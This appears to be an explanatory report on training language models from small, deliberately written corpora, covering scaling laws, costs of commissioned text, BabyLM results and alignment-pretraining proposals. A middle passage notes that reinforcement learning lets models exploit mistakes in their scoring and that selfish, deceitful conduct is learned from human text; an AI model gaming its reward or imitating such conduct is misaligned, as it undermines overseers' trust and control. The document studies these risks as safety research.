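# Small, Deliberately Written Training Corpora: Can They Produce Language Models That Are Both Capable and Safer?

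## What is a deliberately written corpus, and what is it supposed to achieve?

A language model is a program that predicts text, and nearly everything it can do comes from the text its developers train it on, which is called its corpus. Developers train the models behind today's chatbots mostly on web pages, which contain trillions of words and include harmful material. A deliberately written corpus is one that people or other language models write for training, so somebody decides what goes into it. Its advocates hope that a corpus far smaller than the web can still produce a useful model, and that the model will be easier to trust because its developers never showed it bomb recipes or stories about treacherous machines.

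### How text turns into abilities and habits

Training starts with pretraining, the longest stage. Software cuts the corpus into tokens (a token is about three quarters of an English word) and feeds the model a stretch of them. The model gives a probability to every token that could come next. The software then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that actually came next would have received a slightly higher probability. It repeats this across the whole corpus. The model's error is called the loss, which is the average, over all tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A lower loss means better predictions.

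The model learns skills that help it predict text, without anyone listing them. Being able to add helps it predict the last line of a worked sum, and knowing how people insult each other helps it predict the next post in a flame war. For a leading system, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The result is a base model, which does little except continue text. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, because web pages often contain lists of them.

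In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it on example conversations and then using reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that human raters prefer or that pass an automatic check. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes the result as a model adept at predicting what one particular character, the Assistant, might say. Marks and colleagues (2026) extended this idea into a more general hypothesis, the persona selection model. As *Story Imprinting* (2026) summarises it, a model learns in pretraining to simulate many humans, fictional characters and AIs, and post-training selects and refines one of them. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the assistant is a blend of whatever voices the corpus happened to contain, and that post-training anchors it only lightly. If that is right, changing who appears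 in the corpus changes which characters post-training can select.

### Why developers went to the whole web

Early language models such as GPT and BERT (2018 and 2019) were trained on relatively small, curated collections such as BookCorpus and Wikipedia. Within a few years, developers were using hundreds of gigabytes of web text, and then trillions of tokens. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) attributes this growth to scaling laws.

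A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it has seen. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the loss no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The N term is the penalty for a small model, and the D term is the penalty for too little text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the fitted values as A ≈ 406.4, B ≈ 410.7, α ≈ 0.34 and β ≈ 0.28. With these values, ten times as much text cuts the text penalty by nearly half, whatever the starting amount. The penalty is 0.48 at 30 billion tokens and 0.11 at 5.9 trillion. Because loss is a logarithm, a model trained on the larger corpus typically gives the correct next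 token about 1.45 times as much probability as the same model trained on the smaller one.

Model size and text also have to grow together. For a fixed budget of training computation the lowest loss comes at roughly 20 tokens per parameter, so 30 billion tokens suit a model of about 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. (Developers can go through a small corpus several times. That helps for a few passes.)

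These figures are a rough guide at best. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula, when fitted on small training runs, predicts the loss of much larger runs poorly, and that the predictions get worse as the gap in size widens. More importantly, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the constants to one mixture of text. The case for a small corpus depends on better text having better constants, or on loss on average web text being the wrong measure, since part of that loss comes from failing to predict spam.

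### From filtering the web to paying writers

Filtering is the mildest way to shape a corpus. Developers take text from the web and remove some of the documents. *OPEN-1B* (2026), a training run designed so that outsiders can audit it, used about 450 billion tokens, some 80 percent of them from the web. Its corpus includes only the pages from one source that an automatic classifier had scored at least 3 for educational value, about a quarter of the total. Nearly every developer filters to some degree, but a good deal of harmful text still gets through. Minder and colleagues ran a safety classifier on a 500-billion-token sample of one carefully prepared open corpus, and it rated 27.6 billion tokens, or 5.5 percent, as harmful. That is almost as much text as the entire corpus of phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model from 2023.

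Curation, unlike filtering, starts with nothing and adds selected text. *Manacá-1B* (2026), a Brazilian-Portuguese model, has a corpus of about 20 billion tokens from three openly licensed sources. Its developers accepted a smaller corpus so that they would know where their text came from. Even so, 73 percent of it is general web text, so curation and filtering are hard to separate in practice.

A language model, called the teacher, rewrites each web page in a form that should be easier to learn from, keeping the content but changing the wording. Niklaus and colleagues used a teacher with only 1.7 billion parameters to turn web pages into tutorials, question-and-answer lists, tables and mathematics problems. They released the result as FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens. Another project, Nemotron-CC, rephrased two trillion tokens.

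In fully synthetic text, a teacher model writes new documents, usually from a list of topics or short seed passages. The phi-1.5 corpus and SYNTH, a 2025 dataset, consist mostly or wholly of such text. The developers choose the topics, but the teacher was normally trained on web text, so some patterns in web text can carry over into the new documents. Only a commissioned corpus, which people are paid to write, avoids this, and only if the writers do not use a chatbot.

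The table also includes two collections of human text to show a wider range of sizes. BabyLM is a research competition that limits entrants to 10 or 100 million words, and talkie is a model trained on 260 billion tokens of human writing. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) is the web-scale example, with all the training data documented and published. Its training mix of about 6 trillion tokens, roughly 76 percent of them from web pages, was drawn from a pool of 9 trillion cleaned tokens. The last column of the table assumes a person reads 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year.

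| Corpus | Kind of text | Size | Years for one person to read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyLM | human text, capped by the rules | 10 to 100 million words | 0.3 to 3 |
| *Manacá-1B* | curated, Portuguese | 20 billion tokens | 500 |
| phi-1.5 | mostly synthetic, textbook style | 30 billion tokens | 750 |
| SYNTH | synthetic | about 75 billion tokens | 1,900 |
| talkie | human text | 260 billion tokens | 6,500 |
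| *OPEN-1B* | filtered, mostly web | 450 billion tokens | 11,000 |
| FinePhrase | rewritten web | 486 billion tokens | 12,000 |
| *Olmo 3* | filtered, mostly web | 5.9 trillion tokens | 150,000 |

Corpora described as "small" vary widely in size. The phi-1.5 corpus is about 200 times smaller than Olmo 3's, but still more than 200 times larger than the largest corpus BabyLM allows.

### Four claims in one proposal

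The idea of a small, deliberately written corpus combines four claims. Its supporters tend to accept all four, but any one could be false even if the others are true.

The capability claim is that a small corpus is enough to train a useful model. The web is repetitive and most things on it are badly explained, whereas a good textbook explains a thing once, with exercises. This is a fair argument for skills but a weaker one for facts, because a writer can leave out the web's repetition, but each obscure fact still adds to the corpus's length.

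The ignorance claim is that a model lacks the knowledge its corpus leaves out. Whether this is true depends on how easily the model can infer the missing information from the rest of the corpus. A model cannot work out a date of birth that its corpus omits, but one trained thoroughly on chemistry might reconstruct much of a missing recipe, and a more capable model would presumably reconstruct more. Access to a search engine makes the omission matter even less.

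The imitation claim is that a model does not copy conduct it has never seen. But lying and bullying are not hard to invent, and later training can reward them by accident. It is also hard to see how anyone could write history or fiction that leaves them out. Removing bad examples may not be the most effective approach either, since Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, got a larger effect from adding text about well-behaved AI than from filtering out the bad examples.

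A small corpus is also supposed to be one that people can check, and the table shows how small it would have to be. A team could read all of a BabyLM corpus in a few months. At 30 billion tokens, people can only read a sample or have another model read for them. Suppose an inspector reads 3,000 documents picked at random and finds nothing wrong. The inspector can then be 95 percent confident that fewer than one document in a thousand is bad. But if documents average 1,000 tokens, the corpus has 30 million of them, so nearly 30,000 could still be bad. Sampling can therefore show that a corpus is mostly clean, but it can't rule out the presence of a particular recipe.

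### Knowing how and being inclined to

Under both the ignorance and imitation claims, leaving text out makes a model safer, but the two claims concern different dangers. The ignorance claim is about hazardous knowledge, which is information that would help someone do serious harm, such as how to culture a dangerous pathogen. The imitation claim is about propensity, which is what a model tends to do, whatever it knows. Either can exist without the other. A toxicologist, for example, knows many ways to poison people but has no inclination to use them.

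Researchers also measure knowledge and propensity differently. They test knowledge with an exam, and they test propensity by giving the model a choice and observing what it picks. The remedies may differ as well. Deleting instructions for a weapon is at least a well-defined task because they appear in comparatively few technical documents, whereas selfishness and deceit run through most of what people have written about each other. Roger Dearnaley, a writer on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), suspects that very capable models will fill narrow gaps in dangerous technical knowledge. In *Alignment Pretraining Shows Promise* (2026), Dearnaley is more hopeful about changing what a model expects an AI to be like, arguing that starting assumptions affect reasoners at any level of ability.

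Leaving knowledge out of a model has one advantage over training it to behave well, though. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public) can train away its good behavior fairly cheaply, but they have to find missing knowledge before they can restore it.

### The worry about innocence

The main objection to a deliberately written corpus is that a model trained without examples of harm may not recognise it. People who ask for help with fraud seldom call it fraud. To refuse, the model has to infer the purpose of the request, and it is not obvious how it could do so if its corpus contained no examples of fraud. The same problem applies to useful tasks such as detecting scam emails or moderating a forum.

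In *Building Safer AI from the Ground Up*, Clarke (2024) argues for cleaning the corpus before pretraining, on the grounds that post-training only covers up what pretraining has taught, so a clever enough prompt can bring it out again. An existing language model would score every piece of training text from 0 to 100 for how likely it is to show some unwanted behaviour, such as deceit or power-seeking. The developer would set two thresholds, discard text that scores above the higher one, and have the language model rewrite text that falls between the two, keeping as much of the meaning as possible. Clarke estimated that the scoring would cost about 4.3 percent as much as training a model like GPT-3. Clarke concedes that the model may become worse at detecting deception if the cleaning removes all deceptive language. The proposal was a course project, and Clarke trained no models to test it.

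Dearnaley had gone further two months earlier. *A “Bitter Lesson” Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI* (2024) starts from the observation that a model trained on human writing learns to imitate people, who are often selfish, and that this becomes dangerous once the model is much more intelligent than the people who might restrain it. Dearnaley considers writing the entire corpus synthetically, with every character devoted to the well-being of humanity, but rejects the idea because the model would never have encountered a realistic human character. It might badly misunderstand real people, take them for impostors, or try to improve them. Dearnaley instead recommends keeping the human characters as they are and adding AI characters that always behave well. Tags mark everything the AIs say, and an AI narrator comments whenever a human in the text behaves selfishly. When the model is in use, software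 restricts it to the AI side of the tags, so it would understand bad behavior but speak only as a well-behaved AI.

Dearnaley's *The Best Way to Align an LLM* (2025) argues for doing this through the corpus rather than through reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning searches for outputs that score well, so the model can learn to exploit any mistake in the scoring, and this gets worse as models become cleverer than their raters. Learning to predict a fixed text involves no such search. If 99 percent of the examples are good, the model should behave well about 99 percent of the time, at least in situations like those in the corpus, and several models checking each other could catch many of the remaining failures. That last step seems doubtful, because the people who write a corpus make systematic mistakes and every model that learns from it will share them, so the models may all fail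 on the same occasions. Human feedback has the same defect. By 2026 Anthropic was nonetheless applying the general idea by training Claude on synthetic documents about an AI that acts well, as Dearnaley reported in *Claude is now alignment pretrained* (2026), although readers pointed out that this happened after pretraining proper.

Martin Skladany, a law professor at Penn State, argues in *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us* that lawmakers should ban behavioural economics and neuroscience from training corpora, including research on loss aversion, framing effects and herd behaviour, so that models cannot use it to manipulate consumers and voters. Skladany's reasoning is that developers cannot foresee every trick that gets a model past its safeguards, and that reviewing the text beforehand is more straightforward. Companies would document what they had excluded and hand over random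 samples for inspection, and governments would test finished models by trying to elicit the banned material. Skladany admits that a model might still infer human weaknesses from the way people talk to each other. That seems a real possibility, since many advertisements on the web exploit those weaknesses. A model ignorant of loss aversion would also give poor advice to somebody reading a manipulative contract.

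None of these three proposals calls for a small corpus. Clarke would keep most of the web, Skladany would remove a couple of disciplines, and Dearnaley wants varied and comprehensive synthetic text, which at the scale of modern pretraining means an enormous amount. The reason for a small corpus is instead that people can only write and read so much.

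## What would it cost to pay people to write the corpus?

Developers take most of their pretraining text from the web for free, so there is no market price for a corpus written to order. The closest substitute is an estimate that Kandpal and Raffel (2025) made for a different purpose. In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, they argued that AI companies should compensate the people whose writing they use, and roughly estimated the amount. They used replacement cost, which is what a company would have to pay people to write, from scratch, as much coherent text as its training corpus contains.

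The calculation uses a writing speed of 30 words a minute, which is slow typing, and a wage of $3.85 an hour, the median of the minimum wages in 167 countries. An hour's work then yields 1,800 words at about 0.2 cents each, so a 70,000-word novel would take 39 hours and cost $150.

This estimate is far too low. Kandpal and Raffel kept it low deliberately, so that their argument would hold even if readers disputed the numbers. It assumes a typist who never stops to think, look anything up or correct a sentence. At this speed, their own paper would have taken about two hours to write, but they say in a footnote that it took considerably longer.

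The totals are still enormous. Kandpal and Raffel applied the method to 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024 and compared the results with estimated training costs, which covered hardware, energy and, for some models, salaries. For every model, the text would have cost at least ten times as much as the training, and they put the usual range at 10 to 1,000 times. For GPT-4, the ratio was 300. Of the ten companies whose revenues they examined, the text would have cost eight more than a tenth of a year's revenue, and three of them more than a full year's revenue.

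### What an encyclopaedia cost

Kandpal and Raffel checked their method against the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, a large text that was commissioned. They estimated that its 40 million words should have cost $85,560. The fifteenth edition, published in 1974, cost $32 million before printing, or 80 cents a word, which is nearly 400 times the estimate. WTTW, a Chicago broadcaster, calls it the largest private investment in publishing up to that time.

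This gap comes mostly from the slow pace of the work rather than from wages. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Further Mention* (1974), a notice about one of the encyclopaedia's editors, gives the labour as 2.5 million hours for 43 million words. That works out to about 13 dollars an hour, a bit over three times the assumed wage, but only 17 words an hour, a hundredth of the assumed typist's speed. The 360 staff and more than 4,000 outside contributors spent the hours on planning, research, checking and editing.

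Eighty cents a word is also a rough figure. It includes the cost of 24,000 illustrations, which a text corpus doesn't need. But the publisher spent the money over 17 years, according to Time's *Circle of Learning*, and consumer prices have risen more than sixfold since 1974. In today's money, the encyclopaedia cost about 5 dollars a word.

Most of a training corpus would not have to meet that standard, though. A model also needs letters, arguments, stories and small talk, which a competent writer can produce without a board of editors. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese article about people paid to train AI, describes an advertisement that offered copywriters at least 45 dollars an hour. If a writer paid 45 dollars an hour finishes 450 words in that time, each word costs 10 cents. The speed is a guess, but it seems about right for plain prose with light editing.

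Experts cost more. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that recruiters now advertise 400 dollars an hour for lawyers to teach and grade models. A lawyer who wrote 500 words an hour at that rate would cost 80 cents a word, so the old *Britannica* figure is a reasonable price for expert text today.

The table applies all three rates to corpora of different sizes.

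| Corpus size | Words | Cost at 0.2 cents a word (dollars) | Cost at 10 cents a word (dollars) | Cost at 80 cents a word (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyLM, lower limit | 10 million | 21,000 | 1 million | 8 million |
| BabyLM, upper limit | 100 million | 214,000 | 10 million | 80 million |
| A billion words | 1 billion | 2.1 million | 100 million | 800 million |
| phi-1.5 | 22.5 billion | 48 million | 2.3 billion | 18 billion |
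| SYNTH | 56 billion | 120 million | 5.6 billion | 45 billion |
| talkie | 195 billion | 417 million | 20 billion | 156 billion |
| *Olmo 3* | 4.4 trillion | 9.5 billion | 440 billion | 3.5 trillion |

Anthropic's finances suggest what a leading developer could afford. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the company spent 4.1 billion dollars on training models in 2025. At 80 cents a word, 100 million words would have added 2 percent to that, and a billion words about 20 percent. Spending has grown a great deal since. The research firm Sacra puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at 18.8 billion dollars for the first nine months of 2026, which is about what the phi-1.5 corpus would cost at the same rate. Such a company might just be able to afford an expert-written corpus of that size, but it would be an extraordinary amount to spend on text that suits only a very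 small model. It could not afford an expert-written corpus the size of Olmo 3's, which would cost more than four times what Anthropic has committed to spend on computing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts those commitments at roughly 800 billion dollars and the company's cash at 131 billion.

A developer might not find enough writers, even if it could afford to pay them. At 450 words an hour, 22.5 billion words take 50 million hours, or 25,000 people working full time for a year. Mercor, one of the largest companies supplying AI developers with human work, says in the 凤凰网 article that it has about 30,000 professionals active in a given week, and many of them presumably work part time. Trying to hire them all at once would push up the price. At *Britannica*'s pace, the same corpus would take about 650,000 working years.

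Kandpal and Raffel suggest that researchers work out "price-optimal" models by dividing a fixed budget between buying text and training on it. Because text is so expensive relative to computation here, it makes sense to buy fewer words, train a larger model than the usual 20 tokens per parameter would suggest, and repeat the text up to four times, which does little harm to quality according to earlier work they cite. This could plausibly reduce the total cost by a factor of a few, which matters a lot for a billion words but hardly at all for four trillion. Curating openly licensed text is much cheaper, but the people building the corpus don't decide what that text says.

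### What developers have bought so far

The human writing that developers do pay for goes mostly into post-training, where the quantities are small. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is a well-known demonstration of how small they can be. The researchers trained LLaMA, a base model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples of a request followed by a good answer, about 750,000 tokens. Three quarters of the examples came from web forums and the how-to site wikiHow. The researchers wrote 200 themselves, in the uniform tone of a helpful assistant, and adapted another 50 from an existing collection. Their own writing comes to about 56,000 words, the length of a short novel.

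The researchers then gave 300 new requests to LIMA and other models, and asked crowd workers which answers they preferred. The workers rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43 percent of cases. LIMA did better than a copy of the same base model trained on 52,000 machine-written examples. In side experiments on a smaller model, more varied requests and better answers improved the results, while more examples of the same kind did not.

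Before it saw the 1,000 examples, LLaMA 65B had already been trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages, which is nearly two million times as much text as the examples contain. Zhou and colleagues propose the "superficial alignment hypothesis", that a model gets almost all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining and the examples only teach it which style to answer in. If they are right, LIMA shows that a developer can cheaply bring out what a model has learned from the web, but it gives no reason to think a thousand examples could have taught the model those things in the first place.

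The result was less impressive on safety. Only 13 of the training examples showed the assistant fully or partly refusing a harmful request. The model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test requests, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it tended to fail when the intent was implicit.

Since then, models have partly replaced the people who wrote such examples. *ALMA* (2024) started with 5,000 requests and had a base model write new ones, showing it three to five at a time as a pattern, until there were 100 million distinct requests. To stop common subjects from crowding out rare ones, it sorted the requests into a million groups and drew each training batch from different groups.

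The people who still do this work have moved on to harder tasks. 凤凰网 describes a Mercor project on which several hundred people invented questions a user might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each, and then listed in detail what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours. A model can learn to imitate the answers, and a developer can use the lists to grade the model's output during reinforcement learning. 虎嗅's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a survey of the Chinese data industry, describes the same shift, from labels to tasks, simulated environments and automatic checks. Its sources quote 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about 150 to 440 dollars) for one record of what a user did in an application.

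Paying people to produce training data is already a large business. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026) relays figures from a financial document seen by The Information, a technology news outlet. Mercor took in 614 million dollars in the first half of 2026, about 91 percent of it from companies that build general-purpose models, and it pays around two thirds of its revenue to contractors. That is roughly 400 million dollars in six months, which would buy 4 billion words at 10 cents a word. Developers evidently have the money for a small human-written corpus but prefer to spend it on human judgement.

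### Human or machine, for the same money

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, tested whether people or a machine provide better preference data for the same amount of money. Earlier comparisons had held the number of examples equal instead. Each example in preference data consists of a request, two responses and a verdict on which is better. They trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, first to imitate the preferred responses and then to make them more probable than the rejected ones. The two tasks were giving helpful answers and summarising forum posts.

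A human example was priced at $1.30, based on what an earlier project had paid its crowd workers. For the synthetic examples, a model with 8 billion parameters wrote both sides of a conversation while playing a randomly chosen person, and a larger model compared the two final responses 32 times, with the majority vote deciding the result. This cost 1 cent per helpfulness example and 2 cents per summary example, nearly all of it for the voting. Writing the conversations for more than 100,000 usable helpfulness examples cost less than $16 in total.

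Human data never beat synthetic data at equal cost. Models trained on synthetic data made most of their gains within the first few hundred dollars, then levelled off or got worse. A thousand dollars bought only 769 human examples, which barely changed the models' helpfulness. One model, Qwen-2.5-7B, became worse at summarising after a few hundred human examples and needed about 6,000 to recover. With 13,000 dollars' worth of human data, two of the three models overtook their best synthetic results on helpfulness, but none did on summarising. Splitting 13,000 dollars between the two kinds of data generally gave worse results than spending it all on the better kind.

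The experiment only partly compares human and machine authors, because in much of the "human" data, people chose between responses that models had written. The flat price is also doubtful, because examples in the best human set for helpfulness were nearly six times as long as those in the set whose cost was known. A language model scored the results, although it agreed with two human raters about as often as they agreed with each other. Still, the models kept improving as Banerjee and colleagues bought more of the best human data, while gains from the synthetic data levelled off, which they think happened because it all came from one small generator. If pretraining works the same way, which this experiment can't establish, human text would be most useful in large corpora, where it is hardest to afford.

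### How much could people write?

Up to about 100 million words, whether people write the corpus depends mainly on whether someone is willing to pay them. At 10 cents a word, 100 million words would cost 10 million dollars, which a government or a well-funded start-up could afford. A large developer could easily afford expert rates. A billion words would cost 100 to 800 million dollars, which only the largest developers could pay. A corpus the size of phi-1.5's would cost billions of dollars, and finding enough writers would also be a problem. For anything larger, a developer who wants to decide what the text says has to have a model write it.

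Generating text with a model costs far less than paying people to write it. Banerjee and colleagues paid 59 cents per million tokens of output from a model with 32 billion parameters, while a million tokens from a writer at 10 cents a word would cost 75,000 dollars. At the model's rate, output the size of phi-1.5's corpus would cost about 18,000 dollars, and output the size of Olmo 3's about 3.5 million. Prompts and discarded drafts can multiply these costs several times, and a better teacher model costs more, but even at a hundred times the price, the smaller corpus would cost less than 2 million dollars.

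With a price gap that wide, paying people for text that a model could write equally well makes little sense. A developer could commission a few million words where authorship matters most, such as the seed passages that a teacher model expands, examples of refusals, or fiction about AI, and have the teacher write the rest. Even at 80 cents a word, five million words would cost 4 million dollars. Writers may also be tempted by the same gap to hand in a chatbot's work as their own. Huxiu (虎嗅) relays reports that some suppliers already sell synthetic data with an expert's endorsement, so a developer who wants human text would also have to pay somebody to check that a human wrote it.

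## How capable are models trained on small amounts of human text?

The BabyLM competition, which began in 2023, limits training text to 100 million words, an amount many developers could afford to commission. A model trained on that much text learns most of English grammar and a little about the world, but it can't do useful work. Better training methods help about as much as a few times more text would, but a web-scale corpus is tens of thousands of times larger.

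### What 100 million words buy

The BabyLM Challenge's organisers based their limit on training text on how many words children hear. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) explains that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or at most 84 million by the age of 12, and that the organisers rounded this up to 100 million. Entrants in the Strict track can use that many words, and those in the Strict-Small track can use 10 million. In 2023 both tracks had to use the organisers' corpus. More than half of it was transcribed or scripted speech, including film subtitles and adults talking to small children, and most of the rest came from books and Wikipedia. Entrants may now choose their own text, according to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), but a ranked model in the Strict track can be trained on only a billion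 words in total, or ten passes over a 100-million-word corpus.

The main test, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 percent. EWoK tests everyday knowledge in a similar way. GLUE is a set of classification tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and each model gets extra training on examples of a task before being tested on it. None of these tests requires a model to write a letter, answer an open question or fix a program. In 2023 the organisers also dropped any question containing a word that appeared fewer than twice in the smaller corpus, so the tests barely covered what was missing from the training text.

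The 2023 winner, ELC-BERT, scored 0.74 overall, while Llama 2, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens of text, scored 0.71. ELC-BERT's lead came from MSGS, a test that gives a model examples that fit both a grammatical rule and a superficial one, then checks which rule it has learned. The two models were nearly level on grammar, and Llama 2 scored higher on GLUE, 0.84 to 0.78. ELC-BERT also got extra training for GLUE, while Llama 2 had to work from examples in its prompt. Without that training, Warstadt and colleagues' own small models did no better than chance on GLUE.

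ELC-BERT learns to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides, whereas a chatbot's base model learns to predict the next token from the text before it. Filling in hidden words seems to teach grammar more efficiently, but it doesn't directly train a model to write. GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, combined the two kinds of training. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that it was trained on equal parts of the BabyLM corpus, educational web pages and synthetic text.

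Progress since then has been slow. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025), the best new entry on language tasks in the Strict track scored 58.4, while the best version of GPT-BERT, which the organisers had retrained as a baseline, scored 63.0. The Strict-Small winner beat GPT-BERT by 58.3 to 57.3, using a method that focuses on hiding words the model predicts poorly. Many teams have tried a curriculum, presenting easy text before hard text, but it has rarely helped much.

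In the fourth round, held in 2026, the leading Strict entry as of 6 May scored 80.75 percent on BLiMP, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026). *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes a later entry that had the highest EWoK score on the Strict leaderboard at the time, 59.54 percent, which is not far above chance. Across all the rounds and related studies, the best BLiMP scores that Bazin and colleagues found were 81 percent for models trained on 10 million words and 86 percent for those trained on 100 million. Individual people score close to 90 percent. The models did much worse on rarer constructions, and they hardly beat chance on forming questions, whatever their corpus contained.

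Grammar tests overstate how capable models trained on small corpora are, because models learn so much grammar from the first few million words. In *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026) trained standard models on the two BabyLM amounts, 10 million and 100 million words. The larger amount raised the score on BLiMP, a grammar test, from 69 to 80 percent. On LAMBADA, where a model has five guesses at the last word of a passage and needs the whole passage to get it right, the score rose from 13 to 50 percent. Models evidently need more than 100 million words to do well on LAMBADA.

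A bigger obstacle to usefulness is that these models can't reliably learn a task from a few examples in a prompt. Charpentier and colleagues wanted to replace the extra training on GLUE with prompting, which takes less compute, but concluded that the corpus was too small for this ability to develop reliably. They cite earlier work in which the internal mechanism needed for this ability appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. A BabyLM model has trained on only about 1.3 billion tokens, even after ten passes over its corpus.

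The choice of training text hardly affects how well a model learns grammar. Bazin and colleagues found that GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of conversations with children scored the same on BLiMP, a grammar benchmark, as those trained on 4.3 million words of Wikipedia. Gülbahar and colleagues found that the best BLiMP scores from the BabyLM corpus and from filtered web text were within 1.2 points of each other. Paying writers to produce a corpus is therefore unlikely to improve a model's grammar.

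Text from wholesome sources can still be toxic. Researchers found that the BabyLM corpus, despite including children's stories, was more toxic than BERT's training corpus and contained racist and sexualised passages. Choshen and colleagues released a cleaned version for 2026.

### Getting more from the same text

Developers of large models have usually had more text than they had the computation to train on. With a small corpus, they have computation left over, which they can use for more passes (epochs) over the text or for a larger model. Both help at first, but then the model starts to overfit, meaning it memorises details of its training documents and gets worse at predicting new ones.

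*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) studied models trained on 200 million tokens of web text, about 150 million words. The usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter would suggest a model with 10 million parameters, but the researchers started with 300 million. As they trained for more epochs, the loss on held-out text fell and then rose again. Larger models didn't solve the problem. Even with the number of epochs tuned for each size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

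Their first remedy was much stronger weight decay. This is a standard technique in which the software shrinks the parameters slightly towards zero at every update, so a pattern survives only if the text keeps reinforcing it. Developers commonly set its strength to 0.1, largely out of habit. For the two largest models the best setting was 3.2, about thirty times higher. With weight decay, learning rate and epochs all tuned together, larger models were consistently better, and the loss followed a simple formula:

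$$L(N) = \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}} + 3.43$$

N is the number of parameters in billions. As N grows, the first term approaches zero, so 3.43 is the loss Kim and colleagues would expect from an infinitely large model trained on these 200 million tokens. They assume unlimited computation and compare training methods by this predicted loss.

Averaging the predictions of several models, called an ensemble, lowers the loss further. Kim and colleagues trained several models with 300 million parameters on the same text, varying only the random starting parameters and the order of the documents. An ensemble of three already had a lower loss than the estimated minimum for a single infinitely large model. For an unlimited number of models, the estimated minimum was 3.34, or 3.27 after retuning. The retuned settings used more epochs and weaker weight decay, so each model overfitted slightly more. One explanation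 for the benefit of ensembles, from earlier theoretical work, is that several different features of a text can each help to predict it, and a single model tends to learn only one of them, while separately trained models learn different ones.

Running eight models takes eight times as much compute as running one. Kim and colleagues avoided this through distillation, which trains a new model to reproduce the output of existing ones. A single 300-million-parameter model distilled from an ensemble of eight kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement.

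To express these gains as amounts of text, the researchers repeated the experiments with larger corpora and fitted a curve showing how each method's floor falls as text is added. According to the curves, the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match what larger models and larger ensembles together achieve with 200 million tokens. This figure depends on two extrapolations, one to infinitely many infinitely large models and one to larger corpora. The floors seem fairly stable, since the estimate for a single model moved by at most 0.02 between repeated runs. The best ensemble also did better on actual questions, beating the best model trained without the stronger weight decay by an average of 9 percent on three sets of easy questions about science and everyday physics.

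The same paper reports a larger multiple, 17.5, for continued pretraining, which means training an already pretrained model on more text about one subject. An ensemble given 4 billion tokens of mathematical web text outperformed the usual method with 73 billion. This is encouraging for anyone adding a small specialist corpus to a web-trained model, but it is only weak evidence about training a model from scratch.

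A language model can also extend a small corpus by rewriting it. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) again started with 200 million tokens, this time to train a model fixed at 300 million parameters. They had Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, rewrite each of the 164,000 documents 32 times in the style of a Wikipedia article, which produced about 3.7 billion tokens. Mixing these rewrites with the originals lowered the loss on ordinary web text from 3.55 to 3.41, the same reduction that 1.48 times as much original text would give.

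Rewrites of different documents are normally shuffled together. Joining each document's rewrites into one long "megadoc", with the original at the end, raised the multiple to 1.64. Kim and colleagues suspect that this works because the original has more detail than the rewrites, so predicting it from them is harder and the model learns more from it. They got the best result, 1.80, by splitting each document into pieces and inserting reasoning that leads from each piece to the next. These gains add to those from ensembles.

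Llama 3.1 learned from the web, and some of its knowledge may have entered the new model through the rewrites. If so, the training data wasn't really limited to 200 million tokens. Kim and colleagues think this doesn't fully explain their gains, because the rewrites helped more capable student models more and other researchers have had success with models rewriting their own training text. They didn't test this directly, because a model trained on 200 million tokens can't follow an instruction to rewrite text.

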